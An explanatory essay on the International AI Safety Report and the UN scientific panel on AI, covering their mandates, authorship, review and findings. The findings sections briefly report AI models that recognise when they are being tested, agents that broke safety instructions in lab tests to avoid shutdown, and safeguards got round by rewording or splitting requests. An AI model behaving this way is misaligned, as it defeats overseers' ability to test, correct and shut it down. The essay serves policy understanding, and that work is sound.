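# International state-of-the-science reports on AI: purpose, legitimacy and links to the UN and other bodies

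## What is a state-of-the-science report, and why do governments want one on AI?

In a state-of-the-science report, a group of experts assesses the existing research on a subject and tells decision-makers what researchers know, how sure they are, and where evidence is lacking. The report does not present new experiments or recommend policies. The best-known examples are the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body.

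Two series of such reports now cover AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025 and February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do them. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026. The panel published a preliminary report that July.

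### What the authors may and may not do

Governments set nearly the same limits for the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that launched the International AI Safety Report, called for a summary of "the best of existing research" with no policy or regulatory recommendations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) called for the panel to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year.

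Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, illustrate what that phrase means. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that these models benefit researchers and users with few resources, that developers cannot recall them after release, and that their safeguards are easier to remove. A minister considering restrictions on such models needs to know all of this, but the report does not say whether to impose them, because the answer depends on how much a government values cheap access against the danger of misuse, which no study can settle.

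It is hard for these reports to avoid recommending policy. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's work as non-prescriptive, but it makes a mild recommendation about the languages and cultures that current AI systems leave out: "Proactive investment is needed". The choice of topics also influences readers. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had addressed.

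A state-of-the-science report should also make clear how certain its findings are. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks backed by robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks that future capabilities may bring, for which the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

A state-of-the-science report is broader than a systematic review, in which researchers take one narrow question, decide in advance how they will search the literature and which studies will count, and often pool the results into a single estimate. No such protocol could cover everything from labour markets to biological weapons, so a state-of-the-science report relies on its authors' judgement to select and weigh studies, which is a large part of why people argue about who the authors are.

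A regulator's risk assessment covers a particular product. The regulator applies a legal standard, can usually demand data from the manufacturer, and ends with a decision. A company's safety report is a developer's account of how it tested its own model. The United Nations panel points out that independent assessors check medicines and aircraft, whereas AI companies largely design the tests by which others judge them, and government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. A state-of-the-science report can treat a company's report as one more source, from an interested party, and weigh it against other work, but it cannot make the company fill the gaps.

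### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Many competent assessments go unread. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) tried to explain why, using cases from water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They then published the argument as a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), and students of scientific advice still use its three tests of salience, credibility and legitimacy.

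The working paper develops the tests from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. The scientist may answer a question the official does not have, or answer the right one a year late. Salience is how relevant information is to the choices its user faces, including its timing and scale. For example, farmers need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall.

If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official has to decide whom to believe, usually without being able to check the science. So the official looks at who took part, which organisations backed the work, and whether they have been right before. Credibility is the user's perception that the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.

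Finally, a report may have to serve several officials from places with different interests. Each will want to know how the experts framed the problem and whether anyone considered that official's concerns. Legitimacy is the perception that the process was unbiased and fair.

All of these are judgements by an audience, so the US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe can reach opposite verdicts on the same document. A report has to satisfy its audience on every count, and the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1993 to 1995 is the standard example of one that did not. According to UNEP's *Global Biodiversity Assessment* (2002) announcement, thirteen teams worked with some 300 authors from over 50 countries, and several hundred scientists from more than 80 countries reviewed parts of the text. The assessment was scientifically credible, but it lacked salience for its main intended readers, the governments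 party to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Cash and colleagues recount that these governments had little interest in the questions the assessors had asked and largely ignored the report. The early IPCC put credibility first, with peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries then began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from the developing world.

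Improving a report on one test can weaken it on another. Involving officials helps the experts ask useful questions, but it also invites suspicion that politics has biased the science. Keeping officials out has the reverse effect. Inviting more participants makes the process fairer, but it can make the report's focus so unclear that some readers no longer find their own problem in it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading machine-learning conference take on the task, traces the IPCC's credibility partly to the role of governments in choosing experts and setting the scope. Cash and colleagues would say that this role helps salience but might threaten credibility, and both views may be right for different audiences.

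One weakness of the framework is that it includes thresholds that vary from issue to issue but doesn't specify where they lie. Researchers can easily use it to explain why governments ignored a past report, but it is much harder to predict whether governments will ignore the next one, so the framework works better as a list of things that can go wrong.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments want these reports on AI largely because they have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm.

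The United Nations panel describes the problem slightly differently, saying that policymakers need evidence to decide, but by the time it exists, "it might be too late". That wording mentions only the danger of waiting. The International AI Safety Report describes a true dilemma, because acting too soon also has drawbacks.

Other technologies have posed the same difficulty, but AI makes it worse in several ways. The most basic is that much of the evidence is private. In 2025, by the UN panel's figures, 91% of notable AI models came from the private sector. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the most current data on what frontier systems can do, and on how people use them, is largely proprietary, and companies guard it for competitive reasons. Climate assessments can draw on published papers and data from member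 states, whereas AI assessments need the cooperation of the firms whose products are under discussion, and commercial interest can influence what those firms share.

Much of the public research on AI never goes through peer review, because the field moves so fast that researchers often post their results at once instead of waiting for a journal. The 2024 interim report states that "not all sources used for this report are peer-reviewed". Admitting only reviewed papers would have excluded some of the most important recent work, but using unreviewed ones means that the report's writers have to do the vetting that journal referees do in other fields.

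AI also advances quickly relative to the time an IPCC assessment takes, typically five to seven years. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would increase nearly four-hundredfold in five years. With a yearly report, it would still grow to roughly three to eight times as long between editions. Consistent with this, the International AI Safety Report stated in February 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

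Tests of AI models also become less informative over time. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, and some have seen the answers during training. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. More access to company data would not by itself solve these problems.

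Research on AI's effects is concentrated in rich, English-speaking countries, and its findings do not always hold elsewhere. The UN panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing effects near zero. A labour minister in a third country cannot safely assume that either result applies there.

An expert synthesis doesn't remove these problems, because it adds no data. It can get findings to the officials who need them sooner and show which questions nobody has studied. The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", but others would have to carry out the remedies it lists, such as harder tests and monitoring of systems after release.

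### What governments hope to gain

The most frequently cited purpose is to provide a common set of facts for negotiation. The UN panel presents its report each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested parties. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reports that he and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, described the preliminary report as a common baseline for all governments, including those in countries where nobody builds AI.

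These reports also have a more practical purpose, which is to give governments assessments they can't produce themselves. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the UN panel. A UN trade agency counts 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A free assessment by outside experts is far more useful to such a government than to one with its own testing institute. The United Nations says in its *FAQ* on the panel that it "levels the information playing field".

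The same page calls the panel an "early-warning system", which overstates what its method allows. Experts who may only synthesise existing research can amplify a warning and bring it to people who would otherwise have missed it, but only after someone else has raised it. Both series now publish shorter documents between their main reports, which at least reduces the delay.

Another use of a published assessment is to take away governments' excuse of ignorance. At the July 2026 launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and then told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). An assessment also lets politicians draw policy conclusions that the scientists are not permitted to draw.

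Most of these hopes rest on the assumption that people who share facts will find it easier to agree. Pouget and colleagues write that shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation but has been a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. The first claim is plainly right, but the second is harder to establish from those examples. All three fields have had both an assessment body and some international cooperation, so we cannot tell from them what would have happened without the assessments.

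Interests may also shape which facts a report states. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, records that participants saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI. It also describes how the search for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk, and predicts that AI developers' commercial and geopolitical incentives will produce similar pressure. If so, by the time every party accepts a text, the parties may have removed whatever they could not accept. Governments can also agree entirely on what a model can do and still disagree about who should have it. Shared facts probably help most where governments want similar things and are unsure of the dangers, and least where they are rivals.

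### From the 2018 proposal to the Global Digital Compact

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* of 7 June 2018, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group that could become "a global point of reference" on AI research and practice. The Prime Minister of Canada later published a mandate that named the group the International Panel on AI and asked it to produce reports and assessments at its members' request. Its analysis was to "guide AI policy development", a more openly political brief than either of today's report series has.

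The resulting body, the Global Partnership on AI, had a different name and a less strictly defined role. Fifteen founding members launched it after two years of preparation, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. It had working groups and researched a range of AI questions. By August 2024 it had grown to 28 countries and the EU, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, had absorbed it.

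The idea of a dedicated assessment returned with more urgency after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. On 27 October 2023, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) proposed a body modelled on the IPCC in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. It would begin purely as a fact-finding exercise and have no regulatory power. It would regularly evaluate AI's capabilities and risks and estimate when technical milestones might arrive. The seven authors included Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. They wanted the panel to protect companies' intellectual property so that companies would feel able to share detailed information.

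Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed a global expert panel at about the same time and secured agreement to it a week later. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park brought together the EU and 29 countries, including the United States and China. On its second day, 2 November 2023, Sunak said the IPCC had inspired the panel and announced that Bengio would chair the first report (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The UK government commissioned the report, supplied the secretariat, and promised publication before the next summit.

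In parallel, the UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue the following September. That same month, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and committed to a panel "with balanced geographic representation" that would assess opportunities as well as risks (text reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*). They agreed on the panel's terms of reference eleven months later, in August 2025, and limited it to non-military uses of AI.

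## How is the International AI Safety Report produced?

The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final say on who writes it, what it covers and how the text reads. Experts nominated by governments comment on drafts, as do companies and civil society groups. Unlike with the IPCC's summaries, no government approves the wording.

### The mandate, the chair and the rules

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a report, but the UK, as host, chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio. He had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. In *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK to Chair*, an announcement by his institute, Mila, he describes himself as "appointed by the UK Government". In its statement at Bletchley, the UK government asked the writers to identify research priorities, so every section of the 2026 edition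 lists gaps in the evidence.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules three months later. They give the chair final authority over the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". According to the UK government (2025), the chair agreed these rules with the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The rules apply only to the interim report and the first full report, and they call for a review before any later one. But the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still directed readers to them in July 2025, when the 2026 edition was in preparation. The 2026 edition describes the same arrangement.

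Bengio and colleagues also write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, which sounds more like shared authority. This most likely means that the team as a whole decides the content independently of governments and reviewers, and the chair settles whatever the team cannot. In his foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".

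### Who writes it

Under the rules, the chair appoints the writers. The secretariat handles recruitment and may advise on the mix of people, but it has no vote. For the 2026 edition, Bengio had two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and below them three chapter leads for the report's three main chapters. The team also included four core writers and a writing group of 24. Bengio had chaired the previous edition too. Its lead writer, Daniel Privitera, and scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, advised him during planning for the 2026 edition, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants.

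The report is written in sections, each on one subject, such as cyberattacks or labour markets. Mila recruited writers for the interim report through an open call. Its *Call for applications* asked each writer to draft one or more sections of one to ten pages with a "detailed and balanced literature review", seek feedback from experts and then revise. Writers do not have to be senior. The University of Cambridge reports that Tiancheng Hu, a PhD student there, co-wrote the 2026 section on what current AI systems can do. Other writers came from universities such as Stanford and Oxford, and from research organisations such as Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

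A few people therefore write the first draft on each subject, and everyone else responds to it. A reviewer can point out a missing study or an overconfident sentence, but it is much harder to change which questions a section covers. So the chair's power to choose the writers probably matters more than his power to settle the final wording, a power he may seldom need to use.

The chair also appoints the senior advisers, of whom there were 24 in 2026. Under the rules, they give the writers direction, advice and support, and in the 2026 process they reviewed the full draft. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that people could lose control of AI; Arvind Narayanan, who is far more sceptical of such forecasts; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Because their views differ so much, at least one adviser should object to a one-sided draft before publication, although none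 of them can block it.

### Who may comment

Outside specialists first review drafts of individual sections. The writers then combine the sections into a single draft, which goes to the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, companies and civil society organisations. Bengio and colleagues promise only that the writers, leads and chair will consider reviewers' feedback and use it "where appropriate".

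Governments take part in the report through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a representative, who did not have to be an official. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full report, lists an American nominee from the Department of Commerce, an Indian nominee who was a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and a Japanese nominee from Sony. The panel must meet at least twice for each report, and Bengio chairs the meetings. For the interim report, panel members commented on the scope before the writing began and later on the full draft.

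Under the rules, the chair and the secretariat should seek consensus within the panel. If they can't reach it, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix. Some governments may have expected much more influence. When the UK government announced the panel, it promised in a press release that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". By 2026, the report described the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

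Panel members are also expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of members from July 2025. An expert who has spent months commenting on a draft is well placed to explain it to a minister. But this means some of the people who check the report for governments are also expected to publicise it, so a government that wants an independent opinion would do better to ask someone without that role.

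Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2025 edition lists Zhipu, a Chinese developer, among its reviewers but not OpenAI, and the 2026 list includes no Chinese company. Companies know things about their models that nobody else does, so their corrections are valuable, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their products.

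Thirty civil society organisations also commented, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the African Centre for Technology Studies. Three of the thirty (SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) each had a staff member among the writers.

The rules call for an open process and for transparency about contributors' interests, but they do not require anyone to publish the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies. The report shows that Meta commented on the draft, but not what Meta asked for or whether it got it. Publishing the comments would be an improvement and would take little extra work, since the secretariat already collates the panel's comments.

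### The secretariat

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat members from the institute and five from Mila. The UK owns the copyright and publishes the report under an open licence that lets anyone reuse it.

The secretariat's formal role is administrative. It assembles the panel with the governments concerned, organises the meetings and keeps the work on schedule. It also collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. People who do this work influence a document even if they never overrule anyone, because they help decide which comments look important and which sentences look too technical. These tasks give the host government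 more opportunity to affect the text than any other government has, though that is not evidence that it has done so.

### How the report has grown

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Nominating bodies | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
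| Companies listed as reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |
| Focus | General-purpose AI | General-purpose AI | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI |
| Summit for which it was prepared | Seoul | Paris | India AI Impact Summit |

A team of a little over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. The count of over 100 experts also includes the advisers and the governments' nominees. It is therefore fair to describe the report as written with guidance from over 100 experts, roughly as the 2026 summary does, but wrong to say that 100 experts wrote it.

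The wider review is a more significant change. The interim report thanks five British organisations and three individuals for their help and lists no company. Two years later, dozens of organisations on several continents reviewed the draft, and about 70 other people commented informally. Mistakes are now more likely to be caught, but the added reviewers have no more power than the earlier ones had.

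### Which evidence counts

Under the rules, sources that have not been peer-reviewed must still be of high quality. In the 2025 edition, Bengio lists signs of quality. A good source makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly and accurately with earlier work, considers objections in good faith, describes and justifies its methods, states their limitations, and has been influential among scientists.

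Writers weigh these indicators without a scoring system, so two careful writers could disagree about the same paper. The last indicator, influence, also suits AI research poorly because influence takes time to build, and the evidence that policymakers most need on a new model may be only a few weeks old. Writers who gave influence a lot of weight would favour well-known researchers and older findings.

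The reports also use asterisks to mark references that come from AI companies. In the interim report, an asterisk means that an AI company published the reference or, for a preprint, that at least half of its authors work for one. The 2026 edition still uses asterisks. It gives twelve examples of general-purpose language systems, and eleven of the references have one. The report depends heavily on AI companies for basic facts about the leading models they built, and the asterisks let readers see this dependence, though they don't reduce it.

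Each full report has a cut-off date for evidence. For the 2025 edition it was 5 December 2024, and for the 2026 edition it was the start of December 2025, about two months before publication. After the 2025 edition had been written, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done far better than earlier models on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a signed note at the front rather than reopen the text. In it he admitted that he was among the experts who had until recently thought one of the results out of reach, and told readers to bear the new capabilities in mind when reading the risk assessments. The rules do not mention such notes, but adding one is a sensible use of the chair's authority, since a full review of new text would have delayed publication further.

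The 2026 edition also loosened the ban on original research a little. It contains forecasts of AI capabilities that its team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to faster progress. Bengio explained that policymakers needed a clearer picture of the possible outcomes. That is a good reason, because ministers can plan very little if they are told only that the future is uncertain. But forecasts made for a report have had less outside criticism than published studies.

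### Why only general-purpose AI, and why emerging risks?

The Bletchley statement used the term "frontier AI" for the most advanced models. The International AI Safety Report instead uses "general-purpose AI" and focuses on systems at least as capable as the leading ones. A system can be general-purpose even if all its tasks are in one field. For example, some models that predict the structure of biological molecules qualify because researchers can use them for many different problems, whereas a program that only screens job applications does not qualify.

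In the interim report, Bengio explained this limit by saying that the team had little time and so chose the kind of AI that was advancing fastest and whose risks researchers had studied least. The 2025 edition kept the limit but dropped the remark about time.

Bengio explains that the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to frontier risks, which it calls "emerging risks", after extensive consultation. He argues that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's. Besides the topics mentioned in the previous section, the 2026 edition dropped the sections on market concentration and on the gap in AI research between countries. It added sections on human autonomy and on how societies can withstand and recover from harm.

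One objection is that these choices leave out much of what governments have to deal with. Specialised systems already make decisions about loans, medical treatment and jobs, and can make them badly. The benefits of AI are also largely missing. A minister who reads only about scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons could easily conclude that AI is mostly dangerous, and would be unable to compare the harm a restriction prevents with the benefits it gives up.

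Bengio concedes part of this in the 2025 edition, where he states that good policymaking has to consider the benefits too, and that other types of AI have a different balance of risk and benefit. The defence is that one team cannot assess everything well, that the report uses evidence about specialised AI where it is relevant, and that people will enjoy the benefits only if somebody manages the risks. This is persuasive for specialised AI, because car safety and medical devices have their own regulators and research literature, while general-purpose AI had no comparable assessment before this one.

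The defence is weaker for the topics that the team dropped in 2026. The UN panel was supposed to cover the broader concerns, but it did not publish even a preliminary report until July, five months later. "Emerging" is also a vague term. The 2026 edition covers AI-generated scams and intimate images, which already harm people, but leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition had also listed among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI. That choice reflects a judgement about priorities more than a difference in the evidence. Neither series covers AI weapons that are not general-purpose, because the UN panel is not allowed to consider military uses.

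Governments have different priorities. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he calls for fair access to data and computing power. The 2026 edition covers this subject less than the previous one did, because it no longer has a section on the research gap between countries.

### The key updates of 2025

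A full report takes about a year to plan, write and review, so the team began to publish key updates, which are short reports on one part of the subject. Two appeared between the full editions. The first, on AI capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) page. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to its *Second key update* (2025) page.

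Together, the two updates cover the same topics as the full report, and a busy official can read just the one that concerns their work. The October update was probably more useful, since it came nine months after the last full report. The November update came only about ten weeks before the next one. An update in the spring or summer of 2025 would have kept readers better informed.

### What the 2026 edition found

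The 2026 edition is 220 pages long, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the chair. Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose AI had kept improving up to late 2025, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision, though it still failed at some simple tasks. At least 700 million people used leading systems every week, but adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, and several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but were improving at relevant skills. AI had no visible effect on total employment, but demand for early-career workers showed signs of falling in some occupations,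 such as writing. Safeguards had become harder to defeat, and developers could make systems more robust by layering several of them, but users could still get round some by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and most such measures remained voluntary. Bengio and colleagues thought that progress up to 2030 might slow down, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically.

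That last point is close to advice, but the International AI Safety Report presents it as a finding about how well safeguards work. The report leaves governments to decide which layers to require and who should pay for them.

### What comes after the 2026 edition?

The report was ready in time for the India AI Impact Summit. Alondra Nelson, one of the report's senior advisers, described it as deliberately limited to "what do we know" and as moving towards "real-time" evidence, according to *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, Digital Watch's summary of a session about the report. More frequent key updates would be the simplest way to move in that direction, but none appears to have come out since February 2026.

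As of early December 2026, there also seems to be no public announcement of a third full edition, or of who would chair, host or pay for one. The closest thing to a plan is a 2025 statement by the UK government that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The UK therefore remains the host by default. The same statement confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025, but he presented the report in February 2026. He now also co-chairs the UN panel, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page.

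The public record is clearer about staffing than about funding. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the secretariat's contribution as operational support. Mila contributes its own staff. Neither contribution commits another government to pay for a future edition.

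The mandate is also minimal. The Bletchley statement referred to sustaining a shared understanding of the risks as AI improves, but it set no timetable for later editions and created no permanent organisation. The 2026 edition still traces its authority to that summit. A third edition could do the same if the UK or a new host is willing to run it.

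## What did the UN set up, and what has its panel published?

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The resolution created the UN panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting that receives the panel's report. This gives the panel a firmer basis than the International AI Safety Report, which still rests on a 2023 summit statement.

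### The rules for the panel

The UN General Assembly gave the panel forty members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. They do not speak for their countries and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

The UN Secretary-General must publish criteria, hold an open call and recommend forty people for the panel. The General Assembly then appoints them. The list must reflect expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration", but no country has a right to a seat. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

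UN employees cannot serve on the panel. A likely reason, given in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, is that governments wanted to insulate the panel from UN agencies, several of which have clashing mandates on AI, compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own position.

The panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can add up to three vice-chairs. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply, and members must keep disclosing them.

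The resolution asks the panel for one report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The panel takes this to mean that it can publish briefs separately, whenever a subject is pressing, though the wording could also mean that the briefs are parts of the annual report. The panel's reading is more useful because readers don't have to wait for the annual report to get urgent findings.

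The co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the first such meeting, on 19 June 2026, shows that governments understood the panel's job differently. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India wanted the panel to avoid policy prescription and to give opportunities as much attention as risks. Bengio, answering as co-chair, said the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. Governments can press the panel at these meetings, but the resolution gives them no power to approve or amend what it writes.

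### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can attend. Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the programme consists of a plenary with a high-level segment for governments, the presentation of the panel's report, and discussions by theme. The themes go well beyond the dangers of the most advanced models and include human rights, open-source software, the compatibility of countries' rules, and help for countries that lack computing power or trained staff.

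The Dialogue has little formal power. The United Nations FAQ describes it as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. The President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They identify the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which governments do not have to negotiate. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

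The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have the harder task, as they must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. This is the only point in the process where the resolution asks governments to agree on anything about AI policy.

Keeping the two bodies apart lets the panel describe the evidence while governments argue over values and interests. But governments need time to absorb the evidence first, and in 2026 they had very little. South Korea had asked in June to see the report before the Dialogue. At the launch on 1 July, António Guterres said that the report was going to every government that morning, five days before the Dialogue began (UN Secretary-General, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The Independent International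 Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offered the executive summary in the UN's six official languages, but the full text only in English and French. A small delegation without its own AI experts, the kind of reader the panel most wants to help, would have struggled to do more than read the summary.

### From open call to report

The open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations FAQ, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a place. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus but appointed the members by a vote. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington writes that their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

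The UN panel's forty members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. According to the panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Because of the limit on members per nationality, 36 of the forty seats go to people from countries that together produced about an eighth of these models. This makes it hard to dismiss the panel as an American or Chinese project. It could also leave the panel short of people with first-hand knowledge of the leading systems, but many AI researchers work abroad, so nationality is a poor guide to who has that knowledge.

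At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The FAQ had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July, but with four months until the Dialogue, the members decided that they could manage only a preliminary assessment, which Guterres called a "downpayment".

According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the Assembly in June that the members chose seven themes and formed a working group for each. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the text. In April the whole panel met in person for three days in Madrid, where it settled the structure of the report and set up a small editorial group for urgent decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and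 the panel held over 60 virtual meetings in all.

The resolution has no rule for settling disagreements, so the members made one in Madrid. At the end of the drafting, each member could read the whole text and decide whether to sign off. Anyone who refused could have their disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not stop its publication, and nobody refused.

Ressa told the Assembly that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That may be true of the most alarming claims, but people who negotiate towards the centre will drop hopeful claims as readily as frightening ones. The report is better understood as what forty very different experts could accept after a few months' work.

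Unlike the writers of the International AI Safety Report, the panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after its preliminary report. More outside readers might have caught some errors in the UN panel's executive summary. The summary states that self-driving laboratories, where AI helps to run the experiments, have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. The body of the report instead describes a tenfold increase in data throughput, and a laboratory can collect ten times as much data without finding new materials ten times as fast. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics chapter gives a figure of roughly 60%, compared with 1940, for the United States only. These errors do not change the overall picture, but they matter because many ministers will read only the summary.

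### What the preliminary report found

The UN panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Its evidence comes mainly from the domain it calls "AI science, advances and trajectories". It finds that progress has not slowed and may be accelerating. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. AI agents outperformed human researchers on AI research tasks lasting up to two hours, although they succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel regards the agents' results as a minimum, because AI systems have improved since publication. It also reports that no one can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that some have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

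In its second domain, which covers science, health, education and agriculture, the panel found the strongest evidence of benefit for systems built for one task. One such system has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified. The panel says repeatedly that AI helps most where trained staff, good data and working institutions are already in place.

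An experiment in Türkiye shows why access to AI is not enough. Researchers gave nearly a thousand secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics. In practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints and worked in steps did 127% better. But students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, having learned less despite their better practice scores. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

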